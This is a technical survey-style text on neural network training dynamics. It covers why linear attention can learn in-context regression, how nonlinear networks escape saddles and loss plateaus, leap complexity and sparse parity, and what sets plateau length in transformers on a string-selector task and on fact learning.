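Researchers call attention without a softmax linear attention. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as "purely linear, without softmax or nonlinearities". It is linear in the values if the scores are held fixed, but not in the input as a whole. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025), the formula for one layer is

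f(Z) = Z + W^P(ZZᵀ/N)W^Q Z

where the columns of Z are the input tokens, W^P and W^Q are weight matrices and N is the number of tokens before the last one. The second term contains Z three times, so doubling the input makes it eight times as large. In a linear network without biases, the output would only double.

The usual test is in-context regression, where each prompt contains examples of a new linear rule and the network has to apply it. In one dimension, a prompt holds pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = wxᵢ, followed by a query x_q, and the right answer is wx_q. The slope w changes from prompt to prompt. With suitable entries in the two matrices, linear attention predicts

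pq · (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_q

where p and q are trainable weights. For the pairs (1, 3) and (−1, −3) and a query of 2, the average is 3, and with pq = 1 the prediction is 6. If the pairs are (1, −3) and (−1, 3), the average is −3 and the same query gives −6. The pairs act as the selector, because they determine what the network does with the query.

A linear network can't do this. If w and x_q are independent with mean zero, and independent of the example inputs, the answer wx_q is uncorrelated with every number in the prompt, so the best linear prediction is zero for every prompt.

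Linear attention nevertheless learns much like a deep linear network, because its nonlinearity is in a product that training doesn't change. If every xᵢ is 1 or −1, the average of xᵢyᵢ is exactly w, and the prediction is pq times wx_q. This prediction has the same form as the small network abx, with wx_q in place of x, so it has the same saddle at zero and the same logistic growth. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* derives such growth, with plateaus and drops, for a simplified linear transformer. For D-dimensional inputs, *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) shows that one layer of linear attention is equivalent to a linear network acting on a D-by-D matrix of features built from the prompt.

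The number of drops in the loss depends on how the model stores its query and key weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. The first merges the two sets of weights into one matrix, as theoretical work often does. Training then has only two fixed points, and the network acquires in-context learning abruptly. This fits the equivalence with a single-output linear network, which can leave the origin only once. The second version keeps separate query and key matrices, as practical transformers do, and has exponentially many fixed points. If a network can have learned or not learned each of ten directions, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Training in this version moves from saddle to saddle, and the loss drops several times.

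Multiplying inputs together lets linear attention represent one kind of interaction, but a task can contain others that it cannot represent. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear rule with a nonlinear one, y = f(x·w) plus noise. They found that linear attention extracts only the linear component of f and that the rest acts as additional noise. If x·w has a standard normal distribution, the linear component of f(u) = u³ is 3u, which accounts for 60% of the variance, and the other 40% acts as noise. Under the same distribution, f(u) = u² has no linear component.

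### Additions that supply no interaction

A linear network stays linear when it gains layers, hidden units, biases or skip connections. A skip connection around two layers, for example, adds their input x to their output W₂W₁x. The result is (W₂W₁ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix, which is still one matrix times x.

| Addition to a linear network | Can one input change the effect of another? | Lowest loss on the context task |
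|---|---|---|
| depth, width, biases or skip connections | no | 0.25 |
| recurrence without an activation function or gate | no | 0.25 |
| ReLU units | yes | 0, if x₁ and x₂ are bounded |
| gates that depend on c | yes | 0 |
| linear attention, with c in the query | yes | 0 |

Some of these additions can change how fast a linear network learns. For example, a skip connection can move the network's starting point away from the saddle at zero. But none of them changes the lowest loss the network can reach, provided the original network has no narrow layer.

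Layer normalisation is easy to overlook when building a linear baseline. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. A transformer without attention or activation functions is therefore still nonlinear if it keeps its normalisation layers. An experimenter who wants to test whether a linear network can leave a plateau has to remove them too.

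## How a nonlinear network finds the interaction and leaves the plateau

No experimenter sets the gates in an ordinary nonlinear network, so the network has to develop them during training. It often begins by learning only what a linear network could learn. Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues published early evidence of this in 2019. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises their result as showing that networks trained with SGD learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one that they retain until training converges.

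### The early linear phase

With smooth activation functions, training starts this way because small initial weights keep the functions' inputs near zero, where a smooth curve is almost a straight line. The tanh of 0.01 differs from 0.01 by only 0.003%. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is about 0.5h + 0.4h² for small h, so at h = 0.01 its linear part is 125 times larger than its quadratic part. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that a deep network with such activations stays close to its linear approximation until it first escapes the saddle at the origin. Until then, only the linear part of the target noticeably affects training. In the context task, that part is the average of the two candidate answers.

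ReLU is different because its kink at zero remains however small the weights are. A ReLU network may still learn a linear part first, as the always-on pathway did in experiments by Jarvis and colleagues. But they also found that ReLU networks learned a nonlinear solution to XOR even when a weak linear cue would have been enough. An early linear phase is therefore common but not universal.

### A way down that a linear network lacks

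Suppose a network has reached the best linear solution, and let e be its remaining error on each example. Now add one hidden unit with activity φ and output weight v. With squared error, the loss changes by

−v·E[eφ] + ½v²·E[φ²]

where E is the average over examples. If E[eφ] is not zero, a small v of the same sign lowers the loss. If φ is a linear function of the inputs, E[eφ] is always zero, because the error of the best linear prediction is uncorrelated with every input. Adding linear units therefore never helps, but adding a nonlinear unit can.

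An example is the target y = cx, where x and c are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. This is XOR with 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. The best linear prediction is zero, so the error e is cx and the loss, half the mean squared error, is 0.5. The ReLU unit φ = max(0, x + c) is 2 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so E[eφ] = 0.5 and E[φ²] = 1. With an output weight of v = 0.5, the unit lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.375.

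Gradient descent may still take a long time to find this improvement. If all of the new unit's weights are zero, its output weight has zero gradient because φ is zero, and its input weights have zero gradient because v is zero. The best linear solution plus one idle unit is therefore a fixed point of gradient descent. It is also a saddle, since weights arbitrarily close to it give a lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues build such points by embedding any fixed point of a narrow network in a wider one. One way is to add an idle unit. Another is to copy a unit and split its output weight between the original and the copy. For example, a unit with an output weight of 3 can become two units with the same input weights and output weights of 1 and 2. The wider network computes the same function, and the gradients of both copies are zero because the original's were. ReLU and linear units allow further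 constructions because their input weights can also be rescaled. Fukumizu and Amari described idle and copied units for fully connected networks in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to convolutional kernels and attention heads.

### One escape, step by step

The simplest unit that can supply the product cx squares its input:

v(u₁x + u₂c)² = v(u₁² + u₂²) + 2vu₁u₂cx

The second term is the interaction. While the weights are small, the loss is about ½ − 2vu₁u₂, and gradient flow gives

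dv/dt = 2u₁u₂

du₁/dt = 2vu₂

du₂/dt = 2vu₁

These equations are a special case of those that Zhang and colleagues derive for quadratic units. If all three weights start at ε, they stay equal, and their common value a obeys

da/dt = 2a²

The solution is a = 1/(1/ε − 2t), which goes to infinity at t = 1/(2ε). The weights do not actually become infinite, since the equation holds only while they are small, but this time is a good estimate of when the unit escapes. With ε = 0.01, it is about 50 units. In a two-layer linear network, the weights of a mode with s = 1 obey da/dt = a and reach a size of 1 after ln(1/ε) ≈ 4.6 units.

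The squared unit is slower because each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two. A weight on x doesn't help this unit without a weight on c, since u₁²x² is constant here. The weights therefore grow slowly while they are tiny and speed up as they get larger, taking 25 units of time to double from 0.01 to 0.02 but only 12.5 to double again. The loss falls by about 2a³, which is only 0.002 at t = 45, even though the weights have grown tenfold by then.

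Keeping the terms that matter at larger weights gives da/dt = 2a²(1 − 4a³). The weights then level off at 0.63, where the loss is 0.25. The table compares this drop in loss with that of a linear mode learning y = x.

| Model | Initial weights | 10% of the drop complete | 90% of the drop complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear mode, y = x | 0.01 | t = 3.1 | t = 5.0 |
| squared unit, y = cx | 0.01 | t = 47.9 | t = 49.6 |
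| linear mode, y = x | 0.001 | t = 5.4 | t = 7.3 |
| squared unit, y = cx | 0.001 | t = 497.9 | t = 499.6 |

The two kinds of drop take almost the same time, 1.8 units for the linear mode and 1.7 for the squared unit. The squared unit's drop looks much sharper on a loss curve because the wait before it is much longer.

Half of all random starts give vu₁u₂ the wrong sign, and all three weights then shrink at first. Gradient flow keeps the differences between their squares constant, so the smallest weight reaches zero before the others and changes sign. This makes the product positive, and all three weights start to grow. This fails only if the two smallest weights are exactly equal in size, which has zero probability in a random start.

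### One unit at a time

One squared unit cannot reduce the loss below 0.25 because its output includes a constant that the target lacks. A second unit with weights v = −b, u₁ = b and u₂ = −b adds −b³(x − c)², which can cancel the constant. When the weights of both units reach 0.63 in magnitude, the output is exactly cx.

In this example, the two units grow independently. If the first starts at 0.01 and the second at 0.008, the first escapes at about t = 50 and the second at about t = 62.5. The loss stays near 0.5 until t = 48, then drops to 0.25 and stays there until about t = 60, when it drops to zero. Although the second unit's initial weights are only 20% smaller, they have reached just 0.04 when the first unit escapes. Under the linear equation da/dt = a, they would have stayed exactly 20% smaller, and the two drops would have merged.

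Zhang and colleagues show this more generally for two-layer networks of quadratic units with a single output, small random weights and suitable data. When one unit's weights reach about 1, those of all the others are still of order ε. The time between drops in the loss therefore depends on how much the units' initial weights differ. With more units, these differences are smaller and the plateaus shorter. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of linear attention, where adding heads shortened the plateaus.

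The plateau at 0.25 is an embedded fixed point, since one unit has reached its best solution while the other is almost idle. Zhang and colleagues use invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, to explain why training comes so close to this point. For example, an idle squared unit stays idle, and two units with identical weights stay identical. A network on such a manifold behaves like a narrower network. If the second unit is nearly idle, training runs close to the one-unit manifold and approaches the best one-unit solution until the second unit has grown enough to matter.

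The theorems on fixed points and invariant manifolds are exact and cover deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers. The claim that training moves from one saddle to the next along these manifolds has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues analyse the growth near a saddle for two-layer linear and quadratic networks, argue heuristically for the rest of the path, and only conjecture that units of higher degree behave similarly. They also give a counterexample to any universal rule, a tanh network with small initial weights. Its units first align as they would in a linear network, but aligned tanh units do not generally form an invariant manifold, so such a network probably doesn't go from saddle to saddle in general.

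### Escape times in deeper networks

Rawal and DeWeese calculate how long a deep network takes to leave the origin if its first r weight matrices start at a small scale ε and the others at a scale of about 1. The simplest case is a chain with one weight per layer. If the r small weights all equal w, they obey

dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1)

where κ is the product of the larger weights and Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and target. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds for networks of any fixed width and depth with smooth activations, including tanh and GELU.

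| Small weight matrices | Escape time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ |
| r, for r ≥ 3 | 1/(Γε^(r−2)) |

This is the law for deep linear networks, except that the number of small matrices replaces the total depth. If only two matrices in a 20-layer network start small, the escape time therefore grows logarithmically with 1/ε rather than in proportion to 1/ε¹⁸. The theorem assumes squared error, a single output and gradient flow, and it does not determine the constant factor. In simulations with up to six small matrices, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest ε, and the law then closely predicted the escape times at the other values. A constant fitted on MNIST also worked for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

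The signal strength Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], which holds the average of the target times each input. It is easy to compute from a dataset and accounts for cancellation between different parts of a target. Rawal and DeWeese tested it on targets made of several nonlinear features. Predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, compared with 49% for predictions that added up the strengths of the features and ignored cancellation.

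The law requires E[yx] to be nonzero, but it is zero for a pure interaction such as cx. Rawal and DeWeese exclude this case because their leading-order analysis gives no information about it. Any escape then depends on higher-order terms and takes a different amount of time. In the context task, Γ is 0.71 if x₁ and x₂ have unit variance, so the law applies, but it predicts only when the network starts to learn the average, not when it starts to use the context.

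The squared unit is an example of a higher-order escape. Although it has only two layers, its wait of 1/(2ε) has the same power of ε as the wait of a network with three small matrices, because in both cases three small weights have to grow together.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the first escape without assuming smoothness. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L, so the loss near the origin has the same shape at every scale. Bantzis and colleagues look for escape directions, along which all the weights grow in fixed proportions. Along such a direction, the escape time is logarithmic in 1/ε for two layers and grows as 1/ε^(L−2) for deeper networks, as in a linear network whose matrices all start small.

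A nonlinear network can have escape directions even when the target has no linear correlation with the inputs. For example, take eight equally spaced points on a circle, with labels that alternate between two opposite values. The labels are uncorrelated with both coordinates, so a linear network has no escape direction. A three-layer ReLU network has one with an escape speed of 0.5. The four-pathway account of XOR by Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen gives the growth rate for a two-layer ReLU network when y = cx.

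| Two-layer model for y = cx | Growth of small weights | Time to escape from 0.01 | Time to escape from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear network | none | never | never |
| ReLU network | da/dt = 0.35a | about 13 | about 20 |
| squared unit | da/dt = 2a² | about 50 | about 500 |

A pure interaction doesn't always cause an extremely long plateau. A ReLU network takes only about three times as long to learn cx as a linear mode with s = 1 takes to learn x, because ReLU is just as nonlinear at small scales.

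The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues shows that in the fastest escape direction of a deep ReLU network, the later layers have weight matrices close to rank 1 and their ReLUs change the signals very little, so most of the nonlinear processing happens in the early layers. The guarantee is fairly weak because the largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows only as ℓ^(1/4), and the theorem does not cover the first few layers. In the example with eight points, the direction with a speed of 0.5 has a first matrix of rank 2, while the best direction with only rank-1 matrices has a speed of 0.41.

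The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the fastest direction. In simulations of the eight-point example, wide networks found the faster rank-2 direction more often than narrow ones. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that very wide networks generally find the fastest direction, but they note that finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so the width needed may grow exponentially in the worst case. The claim that deep ReLU networks go on to visit a series of saddles is also a conjecture. A six-layer network trained on MNIST passed two saddles, and a second large singular value appeared towards the end of training, which fits the conjecture.

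### Leap complexity

The examples so far have only a few inputs, so the network doesn't have to search for the ones that matter. When the target depends on only a handful of d inputs, the network also has to find those inputs. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a measure of how hard this is, called the leap.

For inputs that are independently 1 or −1, any target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. When the products are put in order, each one introduces some number of inputs that did not appear in the earlier products. The target's leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. XOR, or x₁x₂, introduces two inputs at once, so its leap is 2. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1, because x₁ can come first and x₁x₂ then adds only x₂.

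Abbe and colleagues conjecture that when a fully connected network is trained by SGD with a new example at every step, it needs about d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d |

With 100 inputs, d steps is a hundred and d³ steps is a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Adding a simpler product to a target can therefore make the whole target much faster to learn. The step counts for XOR and x₁ + x₁x₂ differ by at most a logarithmic factor, even though only x₁ + x₁x₂ has a linear part.

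The exponents come from the small initial weights. With d inputs, a hidden unit typically starts with a weight of about 1/√d on each. If the target is a product of k inputs, the gradient for each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, which is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 1, that product doesn't shrink as d grows, but for k = 4 and d = 100 it is about 0.001.

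When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, the linear term first makes the weight on x₁ large, provided that the activation has a linear part as well as a quadratic one. The weight on x₂ then grows faster because the other weights it depends on are already large. In the equations for the squared unit, u₂ grows at a rate of 0.0002 when v and u₁ are both 0.01, and at 0.5 when they are both 0.5. A linear network can also learn x₁, which lowers its loss on this target from 1 to 0.5, but it has no unit in which a large weight on x₁ could speed up the learning of x₁x₂.

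Abbe and colleagues tested the idea on a target with four nested products, which used 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The loss of a network with 300 hidden units fell in four stages, with plateaus between them. Their proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gaussian inputs and certain types of target, under a modified SGD that trains the layers one after the other and projects the weights after each step. It establishes the sequence of saddles only when successive leaps get larger.

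The context task has a leap of 1 if x₁ and x₂ are also 1 or −1, since x₁ and x₂ appear on their own and the products cx₁ and cx₂ each add only one new variable, c. The leap doesn't directly predict anything about Sahasrabudhe's string task, in which the network sees the same examples many times and the answer depends on arbitrary pairings of strings.

### Sparse parity

The product of k inputs out of n is called a sparse parity, and its leap is k. It is an extreme case of an interaction because a partly correct product is uncorrelated with the target. For example, if the target is x₁x₂x₃, neither x₁x₂ nor x₁x₂x₄ is correlated with it. Escaping the plateau also takes longer with each added factor. For a product of three inputs and a unit that cubes its input, the small weights obey da/dt = 6a³. From initial weights of 0.01, the escape takes about 833 units of time, compared with 50 for a product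 of two.

Neural networks can nevertheless learn small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on parities of k inputs out of n, with k from 2 to 4 and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. For 15 network designs, every combination of batch size, loss function and type of initial weights had a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 random trials reached 100% accuracy on a test batch within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and the exponent was larger for larger n. For most designs, the error stayed on a long plateau before falling rapidly.

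Barak and colleagues argue that training steadily strengthens the right weights long before the loss changes, because the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant inputs than for the others. They give several reasons to doubt that SGD just searches at random until it finds the right inputs. In a random search, some runs would get lucky and finish very early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended much more on the initial weights than on the random choice of training examples.

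They prove a version of this for a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions of the input. Under gradient flow, the network's error stays at or above 49% for almost all of training, which is barely better than guessing. But networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raise their input to the power k avoided a long plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning.

### When a nonlinear network stays on the plateau

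Some nonlinear networks can't represent the interaction either. Since tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), a tanh network without biases gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, whatever its depth. The target cx has the same value for (x, c) and (−x, −c), so the network's best prediction is zero and its lowest loss is 0.5, the same as for a linear network. Adding biases or switching to GELU, which has a quadratic part, removes this restriction.

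Other networks can represent the interaction but never learn it because of their initial weights. If two squared units start with identical weights, they stay identical, and the loss on cx can't fall below 0.25. Random initial weights prevent exact copies, but units can also become alike during training. In shallow ReLU networks, groups of units often end up acting as a single unit, and Bantzis and colleagues note that these groups sometimes fail to split when the network needs their units to act separately.

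More often, the training run may be too short. Paren trained transformers and MLPs on parities of half the input bits, so longer inputs also meant products with more factors. One series of transformer runs used 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. Another, with wider transformers, 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps, had lower test accuracy. Part of the difference is that, with batches of 256, the first series went through its data 320 times and the second only about 21 times. But even when Paren increased the steps in proportion to the examples, larger datasets slowed the transformers somewhat.

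On large datasets, the transformers' accuracy was low even on their own training examples, so overfitting doesn't explain their failures. MLPs, meanwhile, improved steadily with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the transformers had a lower learning rate, more regularisation and about 35 times as many weights as MLPs with the same width setting.

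## What happens inside a transformer during the plateau, and what sets its length

The escape-time formulas apply to networks simple enough to analyse by hand. No such formula exists for a transformer on the string task, so Sahasrabudhe examined the network at intervals during training and varied the dataset, learning rate and batch size to see what lengthens the plateau.

### Early use of the selector

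The earliest sign of change was the z-shuffle gap, the increase in loss from shuffling the selectors among the examples. Averaged over several values of K, the gap passed 0.1 nats 0.52 ± 0.14 of the waiting time before the loss dropped, so the transformer started to use the selector about halfway through the wait.

Part of this lead comes from the choice of thresholds. Shuffled selectors carry no information about the answer, so on average a network can't get below log K with them. If its loss on the intact batch has fallen 0.1 nats below log K, the gap is at least 0.1. But the wait ends only when the loss has halved, a fall of 1.5 nats for K = 20. So when the gap first appears, the loss may already be falling, but too little to notice on a curve that starts at 3 nats. The early gap is good evidence that the transition begins gradually, but weaker evidence that something changed inside the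 network before the loss changed at all.

Accuracy also rose early. About halfway through the waiting time, the transformer got 15.4% of the answers right with K = 10 and 8.3% with K = 20, compared with the 10% and 5% it would score by always giving the same candidate for a string.

Sahasrabudhe illustrates the lead with a K = 20 run in which the gap appeared around step 2,750 and the loss dropped around step 8,700. The 8,700 figure doesn't fit the other results. The wait for K = 20 is 3,950 steps in the main series and 3,200 in two other tables, and in the accuracy checks the network had 87% of the answers right by step 5,900. The wait for K = 36 was 8,750 steps, so the figure may come from that run, or from a run with another seed or learning rate. With the gap at step 2,750, the lead is 68% of the wait if the loss dropped at step 8,700, 30% if it dropped at 3,950, and 14% if it dropped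 at 3,200.

### Group by group or pair by pair

A string and its K candidates form a group. Sahasrabudhe tested 200 groups at several points in training. At half the waiting time, the transformer had not reached 80% accuracy in any group. At 1.5 times the waiting time, it had done so in 99% of the groups with K = 10 and 87% with K = 20. Sahasrabudhe describes this as a collective transition, in which one shared circuit starts working for all groups at once.

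The results show that the network doesn't finish one group before starting the next. Near the end of the wait with K = 20, half of all answers were right. If the network had completed groups one at a time, nearly half the groups would have been finished by then, but only 1.5% had reached even 80% accuracy.

They don't rule out that the network learns each pair separately. If the right answers were scattered at random over all pairs, regardless of group, the binomial distribution would predict the share of groups that reach each level. Those predictions come close to what Sahasrabudhe observed.

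| K | Share of the wait | Answers right | Groups at least 80% right: observed (predicted) | Groups entirely right: observed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 64.5% | 31.5% (25%) | 1.5% (1.2%) |
| 10 | 151% | 96.9% | 99% (99.7%) | 75% (73%) |
| 20 | 96% | 50.8% | 1.5% (0.7%) | 0% (0%) |
| 20 | 149% | 87.0% | 87% (89%) | 8.5% (6%) |

A shared circuit might still have to form before the network can store any pair. The group counts fit that explanation and the simpler one equally well.

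### A shallow way down

During the plateau, the transformer was near a saddle. With K = 20, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −0.005 and the largest about 2.8, so the loss curved downward in some direction, but about 560 times less sharply than it curved upward in the sharpest one. This ratio averaged 12,100 over all the checkpoints on that plateau, which suggests the smallest eigenvalue was often closer to zero than −0.005.

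The negative sign is probably real. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every character shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the softmax unchanged. The Hessian of any such network therefore has some eigenvalues of exactly zero, so its smallest eigenvalue can't be positive. Sahasrabudhe nevertheless reports a smallest eigenvalue of about +0.0001 after the drop and calls this point the first genuine local minimum. That positive value must be an estimation error, but an error of this size is much too small to turn zero into −0.005.

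However, the curvature doesn't explain how long the plateau lasts. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, an eigenvalue of −0.005 makes the weights grow by a factor of 1.000005 per step, or 2% over 3,950 steps. AdamW's rescaled steps presumably make the descent much faster, so a Hessian measured without the rescaling is a poor guide to the plateau's length.

Sahasrabudhe also compared the directions in which the weights moved between successive checkpoints. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.04 on the plateau and jumped to about 0.8 at the drop. Sahasrabudhe calls the movement on the plateau a random walk, but a similarity of 0.04 is also consistent with steady progress. If each movement is a constant drift plus independent noise, the drift makes up √0.04, or a fifth, of its length. The total drift grows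 in proportion to the number of movements, while the total noise grows only in proportion to its square root, so after about 25 movements both have moved the weights equally far.

### Switching off attention heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Sahasrabudhe took a network with four layers of four heads, set the output of each head to zero in turn, and recorded how much the loss rose. The same head in the first layer always had the largest effect.

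| Stage of training | K = 10: largest and second-largest rise, in nats | K = 20: largest and second-largest rise, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| plateau | 0.019 and 0.012 | 0.022 and 0.015 |
| during the drop | 1.41 and 1.30 | 1.72 and 1.07 |
| after the drop | 3.65 and 3.37 | 3.69 and 3.61 |

Sahasrabudhe identifies this head as the critical component for routing the selector. With K = 20, its effect during the drop is 61% larger than the next largest. With K = 10, the difference is only 8%, and the other three heads in the first layer are almost equal, at 1.27 to 1.30 nats, so the evidence for one special head is weak. Both runs show more clearly that the first layer matters far more than the second, where removing a head added only 0.10 to 0.14 nats.

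The test also does not establish that the head carries the selector rather than the string B. If a trained network with K = 10 lost only the selector and fell back on the marginal prediction, its loss would rise by log 10 = 2.30 nats. Removing any first-layer head raised the loss by more than 3 nats. The network may have lost information about B as well, or the later layers may have produced confident wrong answers because an input of zeros was unfamiliar. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges the problem with zeros and suggests replacing a head's output with its average instead.

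### Attention maps as a bottleneck

An experimenter can give a finished part to an untrained network instead of removing it from a trained one. If the plateau disappears, learning that part was the slow step.

Gopalani and Hu (NeurIPS 2025) studied the plateau in a one-layer transformer. Its main task was to read sixteen numbers, repeat the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. On the plateau, the network got the first output right and mostly repeated a single token for the rest. Its hidden vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The network also learned part of the answer early in other tasks. For example, when it had to rearrange a sequence, it first produced the right tokens in the wrong order.

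An attention map records how much each position draws on every other position. In the sum task, each output should draw only on the numbers it adds up. The share of attention on those positions rose from near 0 to about 0.8 during training, and it was already rising while the loss was almost flat. Gopalani and Hu then shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10, and lengthened it by multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and trained only the later layers, there was no significant plateau. When they fixed the fully connected layers instead, the plateau remained.

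In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bottleneck in a task made entirely of interactions. Each of 16 output bits was the parity of 3 of the 16 input bits. The loss fell in a series of jumps, and the jump the researchers examined closely came when two attention heads jointly learned which inputs one output bit depended on. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost instantly. The parities were therefore quick to learn once the network attended to the right inputs.

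They also studied Pythia, a set of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They took the first checkpoint that could solve a task and copied the attention maps of 16 of its heads into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The effect was spread over many heads, which is another reason to be cautious about singling out one critical head in the string task.

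*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why attention is slow to learn. In its simplest model, the correct output is a linear function of one of T tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it, and the gradient for the output weights is correspondingly small. The attention receives no gradient until those weights have begun to grow. Growth in either then speeds up growth in the other, as with the two layers of a deep linear network. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles it. If the relevant token appears B times in the input, the plateau is about B times shorter.

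In a standard two-layer transformer, the wait grew more slowly with length, as T^0.80, and faster with dimension, as d^1.29. The same trends held, but replacing Adam with SGD made the wait much longer. The target in this task contains no interaction between tokens, so having to find the right token is enough to cause a plateau.

### Plateaus in learning facts

The closest parallel to the string task is in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights on artificial biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a university and an employer. The biographies varied in wording, and the tests about each person used sentence patterns that the network had not seen for that person.

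The network first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the level of the best prediction that ignores the person's name, until it began to learn facts about individuals. This is also a marginal prediction, but on the string task the transformer already uses the string and ignores only the selector.

To find out what happened during the plateau, the researchers trained a reference network and saved it at different stages. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, replacing the new network's attention maps with those a saved network produced on the same text. When the maps came from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Maps from very early in training, at 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained network. Attention at that stage favoured the words that show which attribute comes next over the name. During the plateau,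 the network gradually paid more attention to the name.

The paper's explanation is that, before this attention forms, the error on an attribute value spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the layers that could store the fact. The paper acknowledges that its measurements of attention to particular words are only correlational. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the attention and removes the plateau.

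It is not clear that an interaction causes the delay here. Universities, majors, employers and birth dates come from separate lists, so if each person had a single indicator, a network could pick the right value by adding two scores, one for whether the value belongs to the person and one for whether it is the right type, such as a university. Names do require an interaction, because many people share a first or last name and only the combination identifies someone. But the attention that groups the parts of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, while the attention from attribute values to names kept growing throughout the plateau.

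Attention can't fully explain the plateau on the string task, because the gated MLP and the RNN also had a plateau at log K. The fact-learning plateau also remained when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent architecture. They suggest that any mechanism for moving information between positions can cause the same delay. Using finished attention maps on the string task, as they did for fact learning, would show how much of the transformer's delay comes from learning those maps. If the plateau remained, the delay would have to come from storing the pairs.

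### More pairs, longer waits

In the string task, K affects the height of the plateau but not its length. Sahasrabudhe held the number of pairs D at 10,000 while raising K from 5 to 36, which cut the number of strings from 2,000 to about 278. The plateau lasted about 1,600 steps every time. With 20,000 pairs it lasted about 3,950 steps, again with no clear effect of K.

A version of the task with two selectors gave a consistent result. The first selector chose one of five subgroups and the second chose one of four targets, for 20,000 pairs in all. The loss went straight from log 20 to near zero, without pausing at a level where the network used only one selector.

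In the main series, the wait grew as D^1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.31 for the exponent. Most of this growth occurs because a larger dataset takes more steps to go through. If the network needed a fixed number of passes through the data, the exponent would be 1.

| Pairs | K | Wait in steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 450 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,850 | 24 |
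| 20,000 | 20 | 3,950 | 25 |
| 36,000 | 36 | 8,750 | 31 |

A dataset twelve times larger needed 19 times as many steps but only 1.6 times as many passes through the data. Sahasrabudhe doesn't explain the extra growth, but the learning rate may account for some of it. The highest learning rate at which training reliably succeeded fell from about 0.012 with 5,000 pairs to about 0.0014 with 36,000, and plateaus became much longer near that limit. The main series used 0.001 throughout, which is 8% of the limit for 5,000 pairs and 71% for 36,000. Choosing the best learning rate for each dataset would show whether the number of steps then grows only in proportion to dataset size.

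The results on fact learning are consistent with this. Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rate in all their experiments and found that the plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of individuals. They consider two explanations. The network may be at a saddle, or it may need several biographies of a person to discover that the attributes belong to that person. They think the near-proportional growth favours the second explanation. However, their replacement experiment limits that explanation, because a network given finished attention maps had no plateau and so needed fewer biographies of each person before it began to learn.

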